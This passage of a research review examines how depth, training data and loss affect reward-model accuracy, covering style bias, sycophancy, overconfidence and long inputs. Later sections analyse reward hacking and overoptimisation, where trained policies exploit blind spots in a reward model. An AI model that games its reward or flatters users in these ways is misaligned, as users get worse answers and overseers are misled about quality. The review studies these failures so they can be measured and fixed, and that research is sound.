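An earlier Skywork reward model used the same 8B Llama backbone as the best model in the first table above, but much less training data. It scored 69.9 on factuality, 42.5 on precise instructions and 93.3 on safety. The newer model scored 14.7 points higher on factuality with the same number of layers, about twice the difference *RewardBench 2* found between 8B and 70B models.

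The quality of the pairs mattered as well as their number. The Skywork team found that adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve their starting model. In a separate run, an 8B model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs beat the best open 70B model on average. So when a 70B reward model makes mistakes that an 8B model avoids, the cause is more likely to be its training data than its architecture.

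A small reward model can beat a much larger one on average but still do worse on factuality and safety, the judgments that matter most here. Across seven benchmarks, Skywork's 1.7B model averaged 75.2, compared with 73.8 for INF-ORM, a 70B reward model. On *RewardBench 2*, the small model scored slightly higher on maths and following precise instructions, but lower on factuality (65.8 against 74.1) and safety (89.1 against 96.4).

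Better data also did not stop style from misleading the small models. RM-Bench has an easy setting, in which the right answer has the more elaborate style, and a hard setting, in which the wrong answer does. All four Skywork models with Qwen3 backbones scored between 90 and 93 in the easy setting. In the hard setting, their scores rose with size from 54.8 to 70.1. INF-ORM has a large backbone but scored only 54.0 in the hard setting, so size doesn't guarantee that a model will judge answers correctly despite their style either.

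### Depth at a fixed number of parameters

Researchers can separate depth from size by making a model narrower as they add layers. Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues did this at 41, 134 and 374 million parameters in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (2023). They narrowed only the MLPs, keeping attention and the residual stream at the same width. They fine-tuned the models on tasks that combine familiar words and structures in new ways, such as turning a sentence into a logical formula.

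Deeper models did better, even when the researchers compared them at points in training where they predicted ordinary text equally well. Most of the benefit came from the first few layers, and accuracy levelled off between two and six layers on three of the four tasks. This levelling off partly reflects how easy some test items were, because even the deepest models consistently failed on new sentence structures.

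*Physics of Language Models* (2024) found a much stronger effect on artificial school maths problems, in which each quantity depends on several others. The researchers trained small models from scratch on problems with up to 21 operations and tested them on longer ones. The models in this table have roughly the same number of parameters. The average covers all the test sets, and the last column covers one set of problems that need 32 operations.

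| Layers | Width | Average accuracy | 32-operation problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,920 | 68.6 | 27.3 |
| 8 | 1,344 | 91.3 | 82.6 |
| 12 | 1,088 | 92.1 | 88.0 |
| 16 | 960 | 95.0 | 89.5 |
| 20 | 832 | 94.7 | 90.9 |

A 20-layer model averaged 94.0%, far above the wide four-layer model, which had about twice as many parameters. Before writing a solution, a model has to work out which quantities the answer depends on. Probes showed that lower layers identified quantities directly connected to the question, while higher layers identified those further along the chain of dependencies. A reward model that checks for a contradiction would also have to follow dependencies, though natural text rarely has chains this long.

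Newer experiments on general language models have produced conflicting results about the value of depth. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared a 36-layer model with a 9-layer model, each with 1.01 billion non-embedding parameters, and found the deeper one consistently better. *The Depth Delusion* (Fahim and Karim, 2026) found that a 64-layer model with 6.38 billion parameters had a loss 0.12 higher than a 32-layer model with 6.86 billion. The deeper model's slightly smaller parameter count could account for some of this difference.

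*DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten model designs at about 400 million parameters, tuning the learning rate for each. Going from 16 to 32 layers raised the loss slightly in the standard design, from 2.759 to 2.782, but lowered it from 2.729 to 2.699 in a design with several parallel residual streams. A design that lets each layer directly use the outputs of all earlier layers also improved with depth. The benefit of extra layers therefore depends on how information passes between them.

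*Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) reached a similar result at 3 billion parameters. The deep model did worse than the wide one with standard normalisation, because it was harder to train, but did better with a changed form of normalisation, especially on tests that require reasoning.

For standard designs, these results suggest that having fewer than about eight layers can seriously harm a reward model, while the difference between 16 and 32 layers may be small if the shorter model has the same number of parameters. Truncating the backbone does more harm because it also removes parameters. According to *DepthBench*, recent large models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 use related residual designs. If those models make better use of their upper layers, removing layers could damage reward models built on them more than those built on Llama or Qwen.

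### Reward models that write before they score

Generative reward models gain extra steps of computation by writing out their reasoning. RM-R1, for example, writes criteria and then judges the responses against them (*Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, 2026).

The clearest evidence about which judgments benefit from more reasoning comes from varying how much a single judge reasons. The Skywork team's comparison includes OpenAI's o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort on JudgeBench, a test made up of difficult pairs of answers in which one answer is objectively correct.

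| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.4 | 83.3 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 62.3 | 86.7 | 85.7 | 92.9 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100 |
| Skywork scalar model, Llama 3.1 8B | 76.6 | 75.5 | 89.3 | 78.6 |

More written reasoning raised accuracy by 20 points on the reasoning category but by only 4 or 5 on knowledge and maths. The 17-point gain on coding is just seven more correct pairs out of 42. Written steps can only combine facts that a model already has. The scalar model, which writes nothing, did best on knowledge and maths.

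The results for harmlessness are less encouraging. One version of RM-R1 started from an ordinary 32B Qwen model, and another from a Qwen model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. The second scored 4.8 points higher on RM-Bench but 6.4 points lower at choosing harmless responses in a best-of-N test. DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a generative reward model, started from the same Gemma backbone as one of Skywork's older scalar models. On the same test, it scored 63.9 for helpfulness and 58.0 for harmlessness, compared with 63.1 and 59.9 for the scalar model. The two had different training data, but their scores show no sign that writing out reasoning helped with harmlessness.

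Written reasoning also adds computation and time. A scalar model needs only one pass through its layers, which *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes as considerably less computationally demanding than generating text. If a model reads a prompt and response totaling 1,000 tokens and then writes 500 tokens of reasoning, the writing adds only about half as much arithmetic as the reading. But the model has to generate those tokens one at a time, which takes 500 passes instead of one.

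Several papers try to reduce the computation that reasoning requires. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) has a generative reward model write out its reasoning only when internal measures show that it is uncertain. As with early exit, this could fail when the model confidently prefers a polished but false answer. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines scalar and generative scoring. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) trains one model to write an evaluation and another to turn it into a score, both toward the same objective.

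### Whether written steps can replace layers

In theory, written steps can make up for limited depth, but only if they include the computation that the layers can't do. The four-layer models in *Physics of Language Models* wrote out every calculation and still failed, because they had to plan the solution before writing. According to the paper, training a model to write out the plan as well would reduce the depth it needs.

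In J1, a family of generative judges, the 8B Llama version scored 59.2 on pairs with checkable answers, and the 70B version scored 72.9. When the 8B version judged each pair 32 times and took a majority vote, its score rose to 61.9, closing about a fifth of the gap. Writing more text therefore recovered little of what the smaller model lacked. This doesn't fully test the effect of extra steps, because 32 separate attempts don't form one longer chain of reasoning.

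Removing layers often harms a model's writing more than its ability to choose between answers, so a truncated reward model might write poor reasoning and then rely on it. Retraining could repair some of this damage. In the example above, a 16-layer model that wrote 500 tokens would use about a quarter less arithmetic than a 32-layer scalar model, though it would take much longer.

Researchers could test whether written reasoning makes up for missing layers by cutting one backbone at several depths and training two reward models at each depth, one with a scalar head and one that writes its reasoning first. If it does, the model that writes should lose less accuracy as the backbone gets shorter, especially on pairs that take several steps to judge. If both models lose the same amount of accuracy on pairs that depend on a single fact, the missing layers probably stored knowledge that writing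 can't restore.

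## Mistakes that full-depth reward models also make

Full-depth reward models make some of the mistakes that truncation would be expected to cause. They rank polished false answers above plain true ones, and they can miss an error in the middle of a long response. When a full model and its truncated version fail on the same pairs, the missing layers can't be the only cause of those failures.

These failures also limit what a truncation experiment can find. If the full model ranks only 52% of pairs correctly on some judgment, a truncated model can hardly do worse, because guessing gets 50% right. Truncation would then seem to leave the judgment intact, although the full model had never learned it.

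### Four causes and a test for each

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Labels: the winner in the training pairs rarely depends on the judgment | only the data, by adding or favouring pairs that the judgment decides | fewer mistakes at the same depth |
| Objective: the loss falls when the model learns a shortcut | only the loss | fewer mistakes with the same pairs |
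| Head: the layers hold the information, but the score doesn't reflect it | only the head, with the backbone frozen | fewer mistakes with the same layers |
| Missing computation: the layers never work out the answer | more layers or written reasoning | fewer mistakes only after this change |

If new data, a new loss or a new head clearly improves a reward model, its backbone was already deep enough for the pairs it now ranks correctly. Retraining only the head is a good place to start, because new data or a new loss usually changes the backbone's layers too. If all three changes fail, the model may lack the necessary facts rather than enough computation steps. Having the model write out its reasoning helps distinguish these explanations, because this adds computation steps without adding facts.

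### Style against substance

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a subtle error. One answer correctly describes Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. Another is identical except that it says "entanglement" instead, which makes it wrong. A reward model with 8 billion parameters scored the first at 4.48 and the second at 4.47. Adding a clause to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66, above the correct answer's.

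The benchmark presents each right and wrong answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. This gives nine pairings. Style favours the right answer in Easy pairs and the wrong answer in Hard pairs, while in Normal pairs both answers have the same style. The best model in 2024, a Skywork reward model on an 8B Llama backbone, scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard, with 28.4% on Hard maths pairs. Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter reward model scored 56.1% on Hard, but its overall average was slightly lower than Skywork's.

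Most of this weakness did not come from a lack of layers. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) lists a Hard score of 86.5% for the *Skywork-Reward-V2* model with the same 32-layer backbone. Its predecessor, which had much less training data, scored 40 points lower. Larger models also relied less on style in the WorldPM experiments, but the Skywork comparison shows that a model can improve without being larger.

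Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of changing only the weights of the training pairs, not the pairs themselves. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 reward model and estimated how giving each training pair more weight would affect the loss on Easy, Normal and Hard pairs. They then calculated weights that should improve the Hard results while worsening the Easy ones, and retrained the model with them.

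| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 |
| New weights | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 |

The retrained model relied less on style, but it was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the styles matched. Part of the gain may be specific to RM-Bench, because the calculation used the benchmark's own pairs. The same weights reduced the bias in the 2B and 27B Gemma 2 models, which have 26 and 46 layers, compared with 42 in the 9B model. This suggests the bias comes largely from the training pairs and doesn't depend on a particular depth.

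Mistakes can also come from how the score combines information. SteerRM, a method that Wang and colleagues use for comparison, adjusts features inside a finished reward model without retraining it. In its main setting, it raised one model's Hard accuracy by 10.3 points and lowered its Normal accuracy by only 0.2. The layers must already have held enough information to identify the right answer in the pairs the model newly got right, but style had outweighed it.

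The training objective can add to the problem. The Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between two scores grows, and a model can widen that gap by making its top-layer vectors longer, without better evidence for the preference. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that this loss spreads the lengths of those vectors too widely, and identifies that spread as the main reason reward models generalise poorly. Adding a penalty that keeps the sum of the rewards in each training batch close to zero, which discourages extreme scores, improved accuracy on RM-Bench's complex tasks by more than 5%.

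### Whether the answer fits the question

A reward model could score a response well because it reads well, even if it answers the wrong question. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* tested this on reward models for maths, which estimate the probability that a solution is correct. The researchers removed either the question, the first half of the solution steps, the second half, or everything except the final answer. They also paired solutions with questions from other problems and changed the numbers in the questions.

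Removing the question generally changed the scores least, and leaving only the final answer changed them most. The researchers then used the altered inputs for best-of-N selection. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four maths test sets. Different language models wrote the solutions in the two columns, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Input to the reward model | Qwen reward model (1.5B), best of 16 | Llama reward model (8B), best of 8 |
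|---|---|---|
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 35.2 |
| Question removed | 66.1 | 32.2 |
| First half of steps removed | 65.5 | 32.2 |
| Second half of steps removed | 64.6 | 32.6 |
| Question from another problem | 65.4 | 24.0 |
| No reward model, one solution | 64.4 | 24.8 |

The paper concludes that reward models judge whether a solution is coherent more than whether it follows from the question. But the Llama reward model clearly does compare solutions with the question, because when given the wrong question it chose no better than taking a single solution. When the question is missing, the model can often reconstruct it from the solution, which usually repeats the numbers and the goal. Removing the question also hurt the Llama model as much as removing half the steps.

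Best-of-N rarely requires a reward model to check the question, because all the candidates attempt the same problem and most wrong ones probably contain a mistake in the working. A more direct test would pair a correct solution with one that misreads 12 as 21 but makes no other mistake. If reward models fail on such pairs, developers could add similar pairs to the training data and test whether this fixes the failure without extra layers.

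In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem in conversations. They trained an 8B Llama reward model on HH-RLHF, then removed increasing amounts of the conversation before the response, starting from the beginning. Accuracy was 72.0% with the full conversation, 71.9% with half of it removed, 68.5% with 90% removed and 61.8% with 97% removed. They conclude that the model had learned to judge mainly from the response.

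But the last tenth of a conversation often contains the user's latest request, so the model may still have had most of the context it needed. Dou and colleagues found that the relevant parts of the context tend to come near the end. Some responses, such as insults, are bad in almost any conversation, and a model can reject these without reading the context.

Their attention measurements are weaker evidence. Depending on the layer, the conversation received about 5% to 22% of the attention and the response 6% to 20%, so the response did not receive much more than the conversation. Most of the rest went to markers at the start and end of the text, a pattern common in transformers. The researchers' edits to a few conversations are stronger evidence. After each edit, a previously good response no longer suited the conversation, but its reward stayed high and in one case rose from 2.87 to 2.95.

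Their remedy, AttnRM, adds two terms to the loss. One increases attention to the parts of the conversation that another language model has marked as relevant, and the other stops that attention from concentrating on a few tokens. Average accuracy on four unfamiliar test sets rose from 58.8% to 60.7%. The benefit was larger when they used the reward model to train a language model to summarize, a task that depends heavily on the source text. The resulting summaries won 62% of comparisons against those from ordinary reward training and lost 29%. The backbone was the same, so the original model had not been using its layers as well as it could. However, the marks from the other language model also added information, which may explain part of the improvement.

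### When half a response is enough

In *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025), Qi, Qiu and colleagues trained reward models on only the first part of each response. The models used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma backbone. The table gives their accuracy on RewardBench in per cent.

| Training data | Whole response | First 50% | First 40% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 69.9 |
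| UltraFeedback | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 63.6 |
| RLHFlow | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 55.6 |
| SHP, written by people | 70.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 67.1 |

"Shallow" here refers to the text, not the layers, so the results don't show that a model with half its layers would do as well.

These results show that the labels in these datasets seldom require a model to read to the end. The better response often has a better first half too. If two responses start identically and only one contradicts itself later, cutting both in half removes the difference, and a model can't learn anything from the pair. Either such pairs must be rare in the training data, or RewardBench must contain too few of them for the drop in accuracy to show.

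Overall accuracy can also stay the same while particular skills change. With half of each Skywork response, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.2% on ordinary chat but rose from 70.4% to 77.7% on reasoning.

Qi and colleagues also trained separate models on UltraFeedback's ratings for honesty and truthfulness. Using only the first half of each response changed accuracy from 87% to 88% on honesty and from 85% to 84% on truthfulness. A model can apparently predict these ratings without checking whether the end of an answer agrees with its beginning. A truncated backbone might therefore match a full one on "honesty" in this dataset and still miss contradictions that the full one could learn to detect. Training and testing on pairs with identical first halves would prevent this. Qi and colleagues warn that training on shortened responses can raise benchmark scores while moving models further from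 what people value.

### Flattery and false confidence

When a user states a false belief, a good response corrects it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) tested public reward models on prompts that contain false beliefs. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses under instructions to agree with the user and 64 under instructions to correct the user. The reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) also found sycophancy, along with overconfidence, in five high-quality reward models, including the best available.

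*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes two results on confidence. Leng and colleagues found that reward models give otherwise identical responses higher scores when they end with a higher stated confidence. Fein's team found that a hedged correct answer can score below a confident wrong one.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found mixed support in three preference datasets for the obvious explanation that human raters like flattery. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

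A reward model could learn to flatter even from accurate labels. Suppose the user is right in 80% of the training pairs that contrast agreement with correction, and the raters always choose correctly. A model that can't tell whether the user is right will do best by always preferring agreement, which gives it 80% accuracy. It will then also favour agreement when the user is wrong.

To find the cause, researchers could train a probe on the reward model's top layer to predict whether the user's claim is true. If the probe succeeds on prompts where the score favours a false belief, the head is not using the available information, much as AI judges' verdicts did not reflect information that probes could extract. Retraining the head on balanced pairs might then be enough to fix the mistake. If the probe fails, the model may lack the relevant fact, or reward training may have removed it from the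 top layer. Probing the original language model would help distinguish these two cases.

Fein and colleagues found that a simple linear correction, fitted with few labelled examples, reduces some biases without making the reward model worse overall. Correcting these biases probably doesn't require more layers. Linear correction didn't fix other failures. Overconfidence could be difficult to remove completely this way, since a linear head can't reward confidence only in correct answers. Training a nonlinear head on the same frozen layers would test whether this limitation is the obstacle.

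### Long texts and long solutions

The benchmark results on long inputs have explanations other than limited depth, although long inputs seem likely to expose that limit. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested AI judges on whether responses fitted contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. At about 4,000 tokens, all four judges in the first experiment fell below 50% pairwise accuracy. Qwen3-8B, with 36 layers, did nearly as well as judges with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers.

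Tang and colleagues found that the judges often failed to answer in the required format. Their scores also suggest a problem other than poor judgment, since they were well below the 50% expected from guessing between two responses. Training on long inputs raised Qwen3-8B's average over all the tasks from 31.3 to 43.9, above the 37.8 of a 70B Llama model without that training. Scalar reward models, which can't make formatting errors, gained only about 2 points from similar data. The judges' collapse at 4,000 tokens therefore provides little evidence about their depth.

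*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) includes a test that suits scalar models better. The researchers generated responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and inserted a false statement or a harmful phrase at different points. The better response in each pair had a similar but correct or harmless passage at the same point. An 8B Skywork reward model performed well on longer responses, but detected errors near the end more reliably than earlier ones.

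A lack of layers probably doesn't explain this, because distance alone doesn't require extra layers. Huang and colleagues suggest that training is responsible, because the two inputs in a preference pair start with the same prompt and differ only later. Retraining the same model on pairs with errors spread evenly through the response would test their explanation.

Missing computation is a more plausible explanation for errors on long maths solutions, which average about 6,000 tokens in this benchmark. Most scalar reward models ranked around 70% of the pairs of these solutions correctly, while the generative judge Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 90.2%. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to written reasoning. But GPT-4o, which is also generative, scored only 73.1%, so generating a verdict in words is not enough to reach high accuracy.

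More layers did not help the scalar models either. *RewardBench 2* trained two reward models on Llama 3.1 Instruct, and the 32-layer model scored 72.9% while the 80-layer model scored 72.3%. A 28-layer *Skywork-Reward-V2* model scored 78.7%, so some of the errors probably come from weaker training. The rest could still come from too few successive steps, since even 80 layers provide far fewer steps than writing thousands of tokens. To test this, researchers could train the same backbone twice on the same maths pairs, once with a scalar head and once as a judge that writes out its checks. If the judge still did better after both had trained on many pairs with a single wrong step, too few steps would be the likely cause.

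## What happens when a model is trained against a limited reward model

On a fixed test set, a reward model's mistakes lower its accuracy only in proportion to how often they occur. Training pushes a language model toward responses that score well, so a mistake that is rare in the test set can become common during training. If truncation leaves a reward model unable to make one kind of judgment, training against it may do far more damage than the drop in pairwise accuracy suggests.

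### How a blind spot becomes an exploit

Suppose an assistant divides its effort between visible polish, p, and checking its facts, c. The true quality of an answer is √p + √c, so each extra unit of effort on either adds less than the one before. The reward model scores only the polish, as √p.

The first test set contains answers that split their effort evenly between the parts but differ in total effort. An answer with 3 units on each part is better than one with 2 on each, and it also gets the higher reward. The better answer gets the higher reward in every pair in the set, so the reward model's pairwise accuracy is 100%.

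If the total is fixed at 10 units, training the assistant for higher reward moves it from 5 and 5 to 10 and 0. The proxy reward rises from 2.24 to 3.16, while true quality falls from 4.47 to 3.16. This problem did not show up on the test set because it contained no pair in which the more polished answer was less carefully checked.

A reward model that only underweights checking does less harm. If its reward is √p + w√c, where p is polish and c is checking, the split with the highest reward has w² units of checking for each unit of polish.

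| Weight on checking (w) | Polish | Checking | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

A test can easily miss that a reward model severely underweights checking. Even with w = 0.1, the reward model correctly ranks every pair of answers that are equally polished and differ only in checking, because any positive weight is enough for that. Detecting the problem requires pairs in which the better-checked answer is less polished. With w = 0.1, the reward model wrongly scores a 10-and-0 answer (all polish) above a 5-and-5 answer, at 3.16 to 2.46. With w = 0.5, it ranks them correctly, at 3.16 and 3.35.

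*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) treats the same contrast in general terms. It calls two reward functions hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the first and lower the second, a definition quoted in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025). For a finite set of policies, under a mild condition, there is always a proxy that differs from the true reward and still can't be hacked. But *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) explains in restating the theorems that if policies can vary freely, the only unhackable proxies are those that order policies exactly as the true reward does, except in the useless case where a reward is the same for every policy. The evenly split answers are like a restricted set of policies, and training removes the restriction.

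Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, extend the effort argument to any number of qualities. In their model, an agent with limited effort acts as if the weight on quality i were

λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i

Here w_i is the true weight of a quality, r_i is its weight in the reward model (zero if the model omits it), and λ is how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to goals it has already absorbed. Omitted qualities get the smallest weight relative to their true weight. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never allocates more to them than it should, and usually allocates less. The 10-and-0 split is the limiting case of λ = 1. At λ = 0.5 the split is 8 and 2 even if the reward model gives checking no weight, because the agent's absorbed goals still give it some.

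They conclude that reward hacking is a structural result of finite evaluation, not a bug that developers can fix. This conclusion depends on the assumption that at least one quality never affects the evaluation. They argue that a single score provides only one dimension of feedback, but it can still respond to every quality. The formula √p + √c produces one number, and training on it leads to an even split. Their claim that an underweighted quality always receives too little effort is also wrong, because effort depends on how much weight a quality has compared with the others. If the reward model gave polish 0.9 of its true weight and checking none, an agent with λ = 0.5 would put 7.8 units into polish, well above the ideal 5.

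The theory doesn't include layers, but truncating the reward model could cause either fault. It could cause a blind spot if the shortened backbone no longer computes whether a claim is true, or neglect if the head gives that result too little weight.

### The rise and fall of true quality

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of how true quality changes as optimisation continues. Because human ratings were too expensive, they replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose score they called the gold reward. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the gold model's choices, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy.

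They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-N, they calculated the divergence as ln N − (N − 1)/N, which makes d about 1.35 for 16 samples and 2.43 for 1,000. With the starting model's gold reward set to zero, these formulas fitted the results:

Best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The α term describes the early gain, and the β term describes how quickly that gain wears off. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak. For best-of-N, the peak is at d = α/2β, with height α²/4β. For reinforcement learning, it is at d = e^(α/β − 1), with height βd. The coefficients below are invented, with α = 1 throughout.

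| Method | β | d at the peak | Gain at the peak | d at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Best-of-N | 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 2.50 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 2.72 | 1.36 | 7.39 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.4 | 4.48 | 1.79 | 12.18 |

With β = 0.5, best-of-N works best with about 6 samples, and by about 147 samples the chosen responses are no better than the starting model's average. With β = 0.4, those numbers rise to about 12 and 1,400. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning have separately fitted coefficients and move away from the starting model at very different rates, so the table doesn't show that reinforcement learning is better.

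In the experiments, β fell smoothly for both methods as the proxy reward model grew. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on size. A larger reward model could therefore withstand more optimisation before quality declined. The experiments varied the total number of parameters, so they don't show whether extra layers or extra width made the difference.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, where a link such as the one between length and quality no longer holds. A proxy that ignores a relevant feature can produce a similar curve, as in the effort example. Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline. If true quality and the error are independent and normally distributed, and the error has a quarter of the variance of true quality, then on average four fifths of any increase in proxy reward is a real increase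 in quality, so quality keeps rising.

Rewards for individual questions don't follow the smooth average. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest among 10 samples. Among 100 samples, it scored a description of a tornado highest. The proxy reward rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold reward fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

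The team also suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on, but found only weak evidence for this. If it were true, developers could judge a truncated reward model by its validation loss alone. The effort example shows how judging it this way could fail when the validation pairs don't include the responses that training will produce.

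Quality also rises and then falls with some methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to write summaries. The smallest began to overoptimise almost immediately and relied much more on length than the other two. Small WorldPM reward models similarly relied more on length than large ones. The smallest Pythia model has 16 layers and the others have 32, so limited depth could be one reason, but it is also the narrowest of the three.

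No equivalent curve exists yet for generative reward models. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) plots gold scores against KL divergence for reward models of different sizes, but states that the plot is not a fitted scaling law.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no tidy rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

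√min(ln M, K)

Optimisation helps while K is below ln M. Beyond that point, the data can't support further optimisation, and the policy risks exploiting errors in the proxy.

The best of m random draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the mean. Since M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, they can't reveal a response much better than the best of 2M draws. This bound holds however a developer fits the proxy to the data, so adding layers would not raise it.

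However, the proof assumes that comparisons provide no information about responses outside the dataset. Real reward models use what they learned in pretraining to score new responses, and depth might help them do this. The experiments are therefore better evidence about real models than the proof is.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They measured the peak gain from best-of-N on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses each. For the smallest proxy, √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, while a straight line in M explained only 57.1%. However, ln M without the square root explained 99.0%, and it did slightly better than √ln M when the labels were noisy. The evidence for sharply diminishing returns to data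 is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

This work revises the earlier account by making the safe amount of optimisation depend on the data as well as the reward model's size. Under its idealised rule, a hundred times as many comparisons raise the safe limit by about 4.6 units of KL divergence. A rule of the same form fitted proxy reward models with 28 and 36 layers, but the study did not compare depths at a fixed width. It also used no human preferences and did not train a policy.

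An experiment on truncation should therefore compare the short and full models at several amounts of data. If the short model's peak gain catches up with the full model's as the data grows, the short model probably needed more examples. If the gap remains, it becomes more likely that the short model lacks computation or knowledge that the full model has.

### Four depths in one video generator

*CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models at different depths under optimisation. It uses the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1, the video generator whose larger version Mi and colleagues cut to eight blocks. The reward head reads the vectors output by a single block of the generator. In the table, "quality correlation" is the correlation between the reward and a separate measure of image quality. The second column gives the number of training updates before the share of videos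 with substantial movement fell below 30%.

| Block | Updates before motion collapsed | Preference accuracy | Quality correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 420 | 68.2% | 0.41 |
| 8 | 850 | 76.4% | 0.54 |
| 12 | 510 | 74.1% | 0.43 |
| 16 | 290 | 71.6% | 0.37 |

Block 8 was the most accurate and the most stable. The deepest block tested was the least stable, even though it was more accurate than block 4. Depth alone therefore didn't protect this reward model from hacking, nor did it protect *DiT-Reward*, which uses its whole backbone and still produced visible reward hacking late in training.

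The four blocks rank in the same order by quality correlation as by number of stable updates, but in a different order by accuracy. With only four blocks, this match could be a coincidence. The correlation does have an advantage as a predictor, because it was measured on generated videos, which are closer to what the reward model scores in training than the pairs in the accuracy test are.

The table reports no repeated runs or error bars, and other results in the paper suggest they are needed. Two tables give different results for what appears to be the same setting, a fixed reward model at step 500. One gives 54.17% of videos with substantial movement and an image-quality score of 67.07, while the other gives 67.06% and 60.01. If these come from separate runs, variation between runs could explain some of the differences between blocks.

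The result also might not carry over to text. In CORE, the reward head shares its layers with the generator it scores, so training the generator also changes the reward model's layers. A head on block 16 depends on more of these layers than a head on block 4, which gives training more ways to raise the score without improving the video. Text reward models are usually separate from the policy. Su and colleagues also note that the generator can exploit tiny changes in continuous values, while a language model can only change whole tokens. The study also provides no evidence about most of the upper half of this version of Wan, which has 30 blocks.

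### When an accurate reward model gives a weak signal

Besides being stable, a reward model also has to give different scores to the responses that the current policy is likely to write. The spread of these scores is called the reward variance. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. If the variance falls to an eighth, this minimum time doubles, however accurately the reward model ranks responses.

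To test this, they trained a Pythia language model with several reward models, using ArmoRM as the true reward. One reward model ranked every pair as ArmoRM did but gave scores that were closer together. True reward rose much more slowly with this model than with some reward models that ranked only about two thirds of the policy's own response pairs correctly. After one pass through the prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

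The negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful, since it partly reflects the inclusion of a model built to be accurate but uninformative. Razin and colleagues found that policies trained with accurate reward models usually reached a given quality with less KL divergence, and that inaccurate reward models were more prone to reward hacking in longer runs. Best-of-N is an exception because it uses only the reward model's ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

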